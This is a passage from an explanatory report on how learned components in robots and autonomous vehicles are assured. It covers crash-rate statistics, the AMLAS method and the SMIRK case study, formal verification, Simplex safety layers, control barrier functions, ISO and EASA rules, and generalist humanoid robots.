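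Total crashes can fall while one kind of crash becomes more common. Suppose human drivers would have caused 1,000 injury crashes, five of them involving children at school buses, while a robotaxi fleet has 185, ten of them involving children at school buses. The total is down by 81.5 percent, but the danger to those children has doubled. Waymo's published figures show no such rise in the broad groups of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whose injuries have all fallen steeply. But the figures are not detailed enough to rule out a rise for a group as small as children getting off a bus.

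The reply is that Waymo's lower crash rate also benefits real people, such as someone whom a human driver would have hit at a junction, even if the same fleet breaks the law elsewhere. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If regulators stopped a fleet over every broken constraint, more people might be hurt while it was off the road.

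The strength of this reply depends on how much harm meeting the constraint would do. The Austin school district, for example, asked Waymo to stop driving while students were using the buses. Waymo has driven 21 million miles in Austin so far without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had between three and four over the same distance, and about 57 more injury crashes of all kinds than Waymo had. If a pause had removed a twentieth of those miles, and people had driven them instead, there would have been about three more injury crashes, including about 0.2 serious ones. That harm is real, and no Waymo car had hit a child at a school bus. But the pause would have been temporary, and repairing the software doesn't give up any of the safety benefit. Waymo's good average is therefore a strong argument against shutting down the fleet, but it does little to justify leaving a known hazard in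 place.

Most other robots have no such record. Suppose a company puts 100 humanoids to work for 2,000 hours each and nobody is seriously hurt all year. The true rate could still be as high as three divided by 200,000 hours, or three serious injuries a year in a fleet of that size. With 10,000 robots, the same rate would mean 300 a year.

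## How can a learned component be engineered and checked?

A new robot has no operating record, so its makers need other evidence about its learned parts before release. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side, building at the bottom, and testing against each requirement up the right side. The National Academies concluded that machine learning changes all three stages.

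For a learned component, engineers have to write requirements for the data instead of the behaviour. They decide how many examples the network needs and how those examples must vary. To estimate how many they need, they train on a small set, plot accuracy against the amount of data and extend the curve until it reaches their target accuracy. They set that target partly by weighing the cost of more data against the cost of catching the network's errors elsewhere in the machine.

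The building stage changes because ordinary training reduces the average error. Suppose 1,000 of a million training images show a wheelchair user. A network that misses all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to correct this. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the Academies' committee, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that machine-learning researchers generally focus on average accuracy while safety engineers worry about the worst case. The Academies recommend setting a separate accuracy target for each kind of situation, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm.

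Testing changes the most when a component is learned. Testers have to measure errors in each kind of situation and alter the backgrounds of images to see whether the network depends on them. They also have to test whether the machine detects objects it was never trained on. Such a test uses objects the testers thought of, and nobody can check before release whether those resemble the unfamiliar objects the machine will encounter.

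### AMLAS, stage by stage

The most complete public method for dealing with these problems is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case.

| Stage | Work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Find out how the learned component could contribute to the machine's hazards | Safety requirements for the component |
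| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable targets | The targets, and a review or simulation showing that they are adequate |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the examples | Data requirements, three separate data sets, a log of decisions, results of the checks |
| 4. Training | Train several networks and choose one | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Have independent testers use data the developers have not seen | Verification results and log |
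| 6. Deployment | Put the network into the machine and test the whole | Integration test results, log of erroneous behaviour |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK operates on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even under these simple conditions, AMLAS required 34 items of evidence.

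### From a hazard to a detection rate

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates when the car would hit them. If that is less than four seconds away, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and the car brakes if it finds one. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, and rated the first as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. That rating is reasonable for an addition to an ordinary car, since a miss leaves the driver no worse off than without the system, but it would not apply to a robotaxi, which has no driver to brake.

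The distances in the requirements follow from the car's speed. SMIRK works at up to 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second. At that speed the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, and most of the requirements apply within 80 metres. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, it needs 27 metres to stop. When a pedestrian is 50 metres away, the car has 23 metres, or 1.2 seconds, left before it must brake. At ten images a second, the network gets about 12 chances to find the pedestrian in that time.

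A requirement based on the hazard would cover those 12 images together. For example, a maker might allow the car to fail to brake in at most one of 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. The SMIRK team instead set its main targets for single images. It took the 93 percent figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then confirmed by testing that this was enough for SMIRK. That would be a weak basis for a real car, because the figure in the guidance is an illustration and is not derived from an acceptable number of injuries.

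The team also added a filter to prevent needless braking. The filter is a second network that compresses each image to about 3 percent of its size and then tries to reconstruct it. It does this well for images like those it was trained on, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unusual, and the system rejects it. These are the results on the independent testers' images:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the filter |
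|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most one miss in five successive images, for at least 99% of such runs | 99.9% | 97.7% |

Neither version meets all four requirements. The detector alone makes twice as many false detections as allowed, and adding the filter makes it fail the requirement on successive images. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets every requirement, but their results use a limit of 97 percent for successive images instead of the required 99. This is probably a slip, but it shows why someone independent needs to check a safety case against its own requirements. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because the team published both.

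### Requirements for data

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, relevant images were those taken from the position of the car's own camera. Complete data had to show pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, standing still or running at up to 15 km/h, from every angle and sometimes partly hidden. Balance concerned the mix of men, women and children. Accuracy required the box marking each pedestrian to be at most 10 percent larger than necessary.

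Covering every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, not counting variations such as dirt on the lens or a bent sign. Developers have to show which combinations are not covered and argue that the gaps are acceptable.

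AMLAS also requires three separate data sets. The developers train the network on one and test it on another, while the verification team keeps the third hidden from them. If the developers could see the third set, they could train the network to pass those particular tests without fixing the weakness behind a failure. For SMIRK, engineers from a different company did the verification.

The dataset had 208,884 images but only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. For mistakes that depend on what a person looks like, the effective sample size is closer to three than to 200,000.

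### Why misses cannot be multiplied

A 7 percent miss rate looks harmless if the network has 12 chances to find someone. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all 12 images would be

$$0.07^{12} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-14}$$

or about one in 72 trillion. An engineer who put this number in a safety case would be claiming far more than aviation's one in a billion for a rather ordinary detector.

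SMIRK's results show how wrong the assumption is. In the developers' own tests, the detector without the filter missed 0.17 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If misses were independent, the chance of two or more in a run of five images would be roughly

$$\binom{5}{2} \times 0.0017^2 \approx 0.00003$$

The tests included 101,564 such runs, so about three should have contained two or more misses. Instead, 216 did, about 70 times as many.

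The misses clustered in time because most of them had a common cause. Across all distances, 169 of the 191 misses occurred in the 778 images where the edge of the picture cut off part of the pedestrian. The detector missed 22 percent of the pedestrians in those images and about 0.02 percent of the others. A pedestrian who is partly out of the picture is usually still partly out of it a tenth of a second later.

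More images do not solve this. If one pedestrian in 1,000 goes unrecognised in every image, perhaps because of unusual clothing, the chance that the network misses a pedestrian 12 times in a row is at least one in 1,000. That minimum would be the same for 100 images. As with the delivery drone's sensors, nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause.

Testers should therefore count whole encounters. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000. Each encounter has to involve a different person in a different setting, because 3,000 images of the same person crossing the road amount to little more than one test.

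### What each kind of check can prove

Simulation lets engineers test whole encounters cheaply. SMIRK's team chose 25 of 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 tests and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres or less from the car. Tests chosen this way can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a child who is running and far away.

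Passing a test in simulation is weaker evidence than failing one, which usually gives engineers something to fix. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) warn that simulators can make a machine look safer than it is because they differ from the real world. For example, many simulators do not reproduce lidar reflections well. An expert panel described by Li and colleagues gave another example, in which a network trained on sharp simulated images will fail if the robot's real camera has a much lower resolution.

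Statistics can put an upper limit on the rate of failures, as with Waymo's mileage. He et al. think that makers should prove that a robot's failure rate is below a set threshold and then keep lowering the threshold, because proving that it will never fail is impractical in complicated surroundings. Such a limit holds only for the mix of situations that the tests represent.

Filters like SMIRK's are meant to detect when the machine has left familiar conditions, which is called out-of-distribution detection. They can accept unfamiliar objects or reject objects they should accept. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the image features it needs for its training task, so it may treat a new object as familiar if the object differs in some other way. SMIRK's filter rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the independent tests, but it also caused 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 of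 them of the construction worker. No construction worker had appeared in the training data, so the filter apparently treated this one as an anomaly. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object from then on, so a single mistaken rejection can prevent it from braking for that object later.

Formal verification is the only one of these checks that can cover every input in a given range. A program called a solver searches for an input that would make the network break a stated rule. It either finds one, which engineers can use to correct the network, or proves that none exists.

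The classic example of checking a learned component is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises uncrewed aircraft which way to turn. Researchers replaced its large table of advice with 45 small neural networks. Each had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 neurons in its inner layers. Researchers used solvers to prove that the networks did not give inconsistent alerts within certain regions. In related work, researchers identified regions in which a network would always advise a weak left turn.

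This was possible partly because the networks were small. Each neuron is either active or inactive, so 300 of them allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these in large groups, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The rules were also easy to write because the inputs were physical quantities, such as another aircraft's distance and speed. The proof did not cover the sensors, so a verified network could still give the wrong advice if they mislocated the other aircraft, much as MCAS correctly followed a faulty reading.

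SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network, and its input is an image of 360,960 pixels. SMIRK's developers relied on testing because they considered it much more mature than formal verification. For image networks, researchers usually prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof is little evidence that the network works in rain.

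How hard a network is to verify depends on its size, the rule being checked and the range of inputs, so there is no single size beyond which verification stops working. The National Academies wrote that, as of the end of 2024, these verification methods did not scale to large, deep networks. In 2025 He and colleagues still saw computing time as a major obstacle. The panel described by Li and colleagues in May 2026 recommended building confidence from several layers of evidence, including simulation, operating data and monitoring, instead of trying to prove perfect performance.

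AI may reduce the expert work needed for formal verification. According to the National Academies, large language models are effective at translating ordinary language into formal specifications, a step that now takes an expert. If AI also wrote the proofs for a robot's control software, a computer could check them, so no one would have to trust the AI. But the check would show only that the software meets its specification as written. Someone would still have to decide whether the specification was right, and no AI prover can solve the problem that "pedestrian" has no formal definition.

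### Rules for cars

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies similar ideas to road vehicles. It covers harm from inadequate outputs of AI components as well as from design errors and random hardware faults. Its table of contents follows much the same order as AMLAS, from safety requirements through data to testing. A further chapter on operation covers collecting data from cars on the road, retraining the network and approving it again.

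ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside the older standards. The 2025 case study *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* examines a network that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The study applies ISO 26262 to the conventional parts of the system and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. It leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 does not prohibit any kind of learning or set a maximum integrity level. The standard concentrates on established kinds of machine learning and does not detail any one method, such as deep neural networks. This makes it flexible, but two companies could follow it and produce very different evidence. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the standard does not fully cover language models in cars, for instance when a slow answer delays steering.

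ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO has listed it as due for revision since February 2026.

### Rules for aircraft

Aviation has moved more slowly. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, issued its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The rules set out general requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply these requirements to particular areas of aviation.

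The proposals build on EASA's earlier guidance for two levels of machine learning. A Level 1 system helps a person do a task, and a Level 2 system works with a person as a team. These levels describe how much the system takes over from people. They are separate from software levels A to E, so a Level 1 system that pilots rely on during landing could still be highly critical. The guidance does not cover aircraft that fly without human oversight, the case most like a robotaxi.

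SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have also been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. They planned to begin with supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. In supervised learning, developers train the network on examples labelled with the right answer.

AMLAS has the same main focus, because if a network went on learning in service, its verification results would soon no longer apply. But engineers often train walking robots by reinforcement learning, in which the controller improves by trial and error and there are no labelled examples to check. The National Academies warn that such controllers can become unstable and crash. Hawkins and colleagues say only that parts of AMLAS may help with reinforcement learning, particularly the stages on safety requirements and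 data.

### Do these methods prevent accidents?

Neither AMLAS nor the SMIRK study offers evidence that the method reduces accidents. Hawkins and colleagues published the first version of AMLAS before they had tried it in a series of case studies, and SMIRK has never been used in a real car. A direct test would need many similar fleets, some developed with the method and some without, and would have too few miles of driving, like any other comparison of rare accidents.

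The SMIRK study shows that the method can expose weaknesses before release. Tests showed that the detector would brake for cones and pyramids, that it missed people at the edge of the picture, and that the filter often rejected a construction worker. A single accuracy figure would have hidden these weaknesses. But the safety case was large even for an empty road in daylight, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on assurance during development.

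The accidents provide some indirect evidence. The AMLAS guidance of 2021 points out that people do not vanish, so a car can tolerate a brief failure to detect a pedestrian it has already seen. The guidance was published before Cruise's and Waymo's cars lost track of people. But it mentions only failures in a small number of images, and Cruise's software lost track of the woman two seconds before the impact, so its engineers would have had to extend the principle to a longer gap.

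AMLAS might also have helped Waymo with closed freeway lanes. Its data stage would have required engineers to list the ways crews close a lane and show that the training and test data covered them. Reviewers could easily have questioned a list that included cones but not trucks.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and many of the other failures were outside it, such as Boeing's reliance on a single sensor and Uber's removal of the second operator. A better pedestrian detector, even with all 34 items of evidence, would not have corrected them.

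## Can a simple safety layer contain a learned controller?

If engineers cannot verify a large network, they can try to build a machine that stays safe when the network is wrong. They add a safety layer, a simpler, separately checked component that monitors the complex controller and overrides it before it crosses a limit. The idea is older than machine learning. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off when its software made a mistake, and Volvo's emergency braking could have provided a similar safeguard in Tempe if it had been switched on.

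### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller runs the machine in normal operation. It may be a neural network that nobody has verified.
- The backup controller can do much less, but engineers can show that it brings the machine to a safe state.
- The monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

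The backup does not have to finish the job. An advanced controller might assemble a gearbox while the backup can only apply the brakes.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and its backup can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs 29 metres to stop. If the monitor waits until the wall is 20 metres away, the car will hit it at 11 metres per second even if the backup works perfectly. The switching rule therefore depends on what the backup can do, and engineers can write it without knowing anything about the network.

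Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two working examples. In the first, a small neural network balanced a rod upright on the end of a rotating arm. The team estimated the set of angles and speeds from which a backup controller could recover, and used it to define a number that is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated set. The backup took over when the number reached 1. The network got control back only when the number fell below 0.1, because a single threshold could have made the two controllers swap many times a second. When someone pushed the rod, the network made things worse, and the backup restored the rod's balance.

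Strictly, the monitor should have checked where the next command would take the rod, since one bad command could move it from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. Nesti and colleagues left out this check because computing time was limited and their estimate was cautious, and the omission never caused a problem in their experiments.

The second example was a small rover driving along a corridor. Its monitor used lidar to limit the rover's speed in two zones and stop it in a third, closest to the obstacle. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. But the corridor was only about two metres wide, and large zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops, so the team made them smaller. They justified this partly by the network's own speed limit of 1 metre per second. That weakens the design, because the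 monitor was supposed to keep the rover safe without relying on the network.

### The gap between a robot and a person

Factories already use a simple safety layer of this kind, which stops the robot when a person comes within the protective separation distance. An arm that moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second squared takes 0.7 seconds to stop, including half a second of braking.

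| Movement | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, before it reacts | 1.5 × 0.2 | 0.30 m |
| Robot, while braking | 1.5² ÷ (2 × 3) | 0.375 m |
| Person walking toward it | 1.6 × 0.7 | 1.12 m |
| Total | | 1.795 m |

The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is about 1.8 metres away, plus any allowance for sensor error or an outstretched hand. The person's walking accounts for more than 60 percent of the 1.8 metres, so better brakes help mostly by giving the person less time to walk.

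The same equation, solved for speed, gives the fastest the robot may move when the person is at distance $d$:

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - aT - v_h$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $a$ the robot's braking deceleration, $T$ its reaction time and $C$ an allowance for errors. Without the allowance, the arm above may move at 1.5 metres per second when the person is 1.8 metres away and at about 0.8 when the person is one metre away. It must have stopped by the time the person is 32 centimetres away. A robot that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working for longer than one with a single stopping distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors two areas. The robot slows down when someone is in the outer area and stops when someone enters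 the inner one.

Until 2025 the formula was in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which supplemented ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that Part 2 of the 2025 edition absorbs the specification. It puts the distance calculation in a binding annex, so a company that claims to follow the standard can no longer treat the calculation as advice. As an alternative, the new edition still allows a robot to touch people if it does so gently enough. The force and pressure limits for 29 body parts are in an annex that is informative rather than binding, though the main text refers to them.

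The standard does not cover most of the robots people worry about. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), it excludes places open to the public and the movement of robots mounted on mobile platforms, so a humanoid in a shop would be outside its scope.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor takes control away from the network altogether. A safety filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe, and the usual mathematics for this is a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the machine's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows only commands for which

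$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that engineers choose. The condition lets $h$ shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

Let $h$ be the clearance in metres between a robot and a post, and let $\gamma$ be 2 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 metres per second with one metre left, at up to 1 metre per second with half a metre left, and not at all at zero clearance. If $h$ starts out positive and the condition always holds, $h$ never becomes negative.

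Many times a second, the filter takes the network's command and finds the nearest one that satisfies the condition. Far from the post, this leaves the command unchanged, but close to the post, the filter slows the robot or turns it aside.

The guarantee fails if the machine cannot carry out the command. To follow the limit down from 2 metres per second, the robot must initially brake at 4 metres per second squared, but the arm in the earlier example can brake at only 3. Engineers can choose a smaller $\gamma$ or define $h$ to account for braking.

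Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, took the second course. Their $h$ is the smallest distance the robot and the person would reach if the robot began to stop now, minus 25 centimetres. They compared two versions of this filter with the standard speed limit in simulations that used recordings of a person's movements, each lasting a little over four hours:

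| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| Filter, free to leave the planned path | 994 | 62.9% |
| Filter, kept near the planned path | 789 | 92.9% |

The standard limit slowed the robot so much partly because it assumes that the person keeps walking toward the robot. The filters instead predict the person's movement from measured speed and acceleration. This lets the robot do far more work, but the person's safety then depends on the prediction. When the team tested the third controller on a real arm, $h$ sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving toward the person, because the person had approached too quickly for the arm to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest an allowance of more than 25 centimetres, which would lose some of the gain in productivity.

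### Results with learned controllers

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test on a real robot. The test used two large networks, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in its direct path. It hit the obstacle in every run without a filter, and in none with a filter based on a control barrier function.

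The table shows how often the arm finished the task, out of 20 runs in each case. The range in the last column covers two ways of collecting more varied training examples.

| Network and task | No filter | Filter | Filter and more varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65–75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75–90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70–90% |

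The filter made π0.5 safe but nearly useless, because it pushed the arm away from the paths in the training examples and into positions where the network had never learned what to do. Training on several routes to the same goal solved much of this problem without adding examples, but it could not replace the filter. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter from the retrained π0.5, the arm avoided the obstacle in only 65 to 80 percent of runs, and in 35 to 50 percent when the obstacles were unlike those in training.

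After only twenty runs without a collision, the true collision rate in any one case could still be as high as 15 percent, by the rule of three. If one could treat the 240 filtered runs behind the table as a single test, that limit would fall to about 1 percent, which is still far too high for a machine that could kill someone. The obstacles also stood still, and the filter protected only the end of the arm. Something blocked the path in every run, so the experiment could not measure how often the filter would intervene needlessly.

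Moving hazards are harder to handle. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter that covered more of the arm cut the collision rate from 66 to 27 percent and raised the share of runs that succeeded without a collision from 29 to 50 percent. This is a large improvement, but an arm that collides in more than a quarter of its runs is still too dangerous to work next to people.

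The slowdown in ordinary production can be modest. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot surrounded by stop zones that grow as it speeds up and shrink as it slows down. The zones added 11 percent to production time compared with no interventions. They did much better than the standard limit in Parma and colleagues' simulation, but the two figures are hard to compare because they depend on how often people come near.

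Results from aircraft flown by learned controllers are much harder to find. The closest system in regular service is probably the automatic ground collision avoidance system on American F-16 fighters, which takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, levels the wings and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. It is a good example of a late switch to a simple backup, but it overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller, and the terrain it avoids is already mapped.

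### What the layer can perceive

A safety layer can act only on hazards it detects. Huang and colleagues' filter finds the obstacle with a neural network and then measures its position with a depth camera. If that network misses the obstacle, the filter treats the path as clear and does not prevent the collision. The filter's guarantee, like the proofs for ACAS Xu, does not cover perception.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a 2026 study, trained filters to judge hazards from camera images. The filters helped, but the robots still collided in 46 to 72 percent of runs in the study's two collision-avoidance tasks.

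Since a second copy of the network would miss the same things, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends a different algorithm or a different kind of sensor. Nesti and colleagues did this with their rover, whose monitor used lidar distances instead of the camera.

A factory scanner can be simple because it stops the robot for anything in the protected area, whether a person, a pallet or an empty box. The factory accepts the unnecessary stops or keeps the area clear. This is harder for cars, because a robotaxi that braked hard for every plastic bag would cause rear-end collisions. Its safety layer therefore has to distinguish a bag from a child, and the more it has to distinguish, the more it resembles the system it is supposed to check. A partial layer is still valuable. Volvo's system avoided most of the simulated collisions with Herzberg without having to interpret the whole street.

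### When the model is wrong

Every switching rule and barrier function relies on assumptions about the machine, such as how quickly it reacts and how hard it can brake. These assumptions can become wrong as brakes wear, loads change and floors get wet. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works out an example in which the robot reacts 60 milliseconds later than expected, its braking falls to 1.2 metres per second squared and its sensors become less accurate. The required gap between the robot and people grows by almost a metre, to 2.86 metres, and weaker braking causes nearly three quarters of the increase. A safety layer that still used the old figures would let people come much too close while appearing to work normally. Any competent factory could correct for this by regularly measuring the stopping distance and recalculating the gap, so an injury caused by worn brakes that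 nobody had measured would usually be an avoidable engineering failure.

Sometimes no permitted command meets the filter's safety condition. If an arm has an obstacle on each side, for example, every movement away from one may bring it closer to the other. Jung, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Body Safe Control of Robotic Systems with Koopman Neural Dynamics*, counted how often this happened with a learned model of a robot's motion. With several obstacles, it happened in 632 of 4,000 time steps, and in 113 after they adjusted the condition to suit the model. That is still almost 3 percent of the time, and designers have to decide what the robot does in those moments, such as braking as hard as it can, as Parma and colleagues' arm does.

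Engineers can allow for an imperfect model by making the layer more cautious, but this also has drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system can let its advanced controller operate only in states from which engineers can show the backup will recover. If they underestimate what the backup can handle, it takes over unnecessarily. A filter can also halt the robot permanently if the network keeps commanding a path through an obstacle and the filter keeps blocking it. A stalled robot is safe in itself, but workers who repeatedly have to restart it may look for a way to turn the layer off.

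### When stopping is dangerous

A fixed arm's backup can simply cut the power and apply the brakes, which requires no perception and hardly any software. Other machines need a more complicated backup.

A robotaxi that stops in a motorway lane may avoid whatever is ahead of it but still be hit from behind. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 109 metres to stop. In fog or just after a bend, the driver may not see the robotaxi that early. Moving to the shoulder would be safer, but the backup would have to find the shoulder and check that it is clear. Pulling over can also be the wrong choice, as it was for Cruise's car with a woman underneath. The backup for a road vehicle therefore needs much of the perception and judgement that the Simplex design was meant to make unnecessary.

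Humanoids show the same problem more clearly. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens built a small work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid, described in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety-rated controller sent a stop command by radio if someone broke the beam. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of this equipment with established methods. In a conventional machine, a pair of switches would then cut the power, but a walking G1 would fall over if it lost power.

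To stop safely, the robot has to keep its balance, perhaps starting on one foot in the middle of a step. This depends on balancing software that runs on a computer without a safety rating. The backup controller is therefore one of the most complicated parts of the machine, and nobody can yet certify it the way they certify a power switch. Ding and colleagues mention one attempt to get around this, in which a neural network predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. The switching rule is right, but the monitor is now learned too, so it estimates the probability of a safe stop and can't guarantee one.

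If a humanoid fell on a worker during an emergency stop, its maker could probably not be blamed for neglecting a known practice in its stopping software. But anyone can keep people farther from a walking robot than it can fall, and a fence or a well-placed light curtain does not depend on the robot's balance. A factory that let a neural network alone decide when a fixed arm should stop would also be hard to excuse, because scanners and separate stop circuits for such arms are well established.

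A barrier function also needs a boundary that engineers can write down, such as a limit on distance, speed or force. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that some hazards depend on what the objects are, as when a robot leaves a blanket on a space heater. The robot can do this while keeping the correct distance from everyone in the room.

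## What changes when a robot accepts any instruction?

A generalist robot accepts tasks in ordinary language, such as "clean the kitchen". Most factory robots repeat movements that engineers chose and tested beforehand, but a generalist robot works out its movements using large neural networks trained on text, pictures and recordings of robots at work. Its makers therefore have to look for hazards without knowing what its owner will ask it to do.

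### What these robots can do

The network that moves the robot is usually a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, pairs this model with a reasoning model. If the instruction is to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, the reasoning model looks at the room and splits the job into steps. It passes these to the action model, monitors the result and tries again if a step fails. A job can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

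DeepMind released the next version on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, it controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives a success rate of 96 percent but says DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. If the figure is per bracket and the robot picks one a minute (an invented pace), about 19 picks would go wrong in an eight-hour shift. Most of those would delay production without hurting anyone.

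Success rates are much lower when the tasks vary. These are DeepMind's own results for the July model on the same humanoid, as reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
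| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The November model's success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the task. If that baseline was the July model, even doubling its success rate on the dustpan task would raise it only to 64 percent.

General language models, which were not built for robots, can now do some of this too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With a sample of that size, the true success rate could be between about 51 and 70 percent, and the simulation posed no risk of physical injury. Performance also depends heavily on how engineers connect the model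 to the robot. In earlier tests, the AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when driving the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when supervising a controller that had already learned to move.

### Why a list of functions is no longer enough

Hazard analysis for aircraft and cars begins with a list of functions. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) points out that this list has to be finite and fixed in advance, but a robot that follows open-ended instructions has an effectively infinite number of functions.

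Listing the basic movements instead, such as walking, grasping, carrying and letting go, would leave out what makes a task hazardous, because the danger of carrying depends on whether the robot is holding a towel or a pan of hot oil. The car industry's exposure ratings don't help much either, because nobody knows how often owners will ask a robot to carry hot oil while a toddler is in the kitchen.

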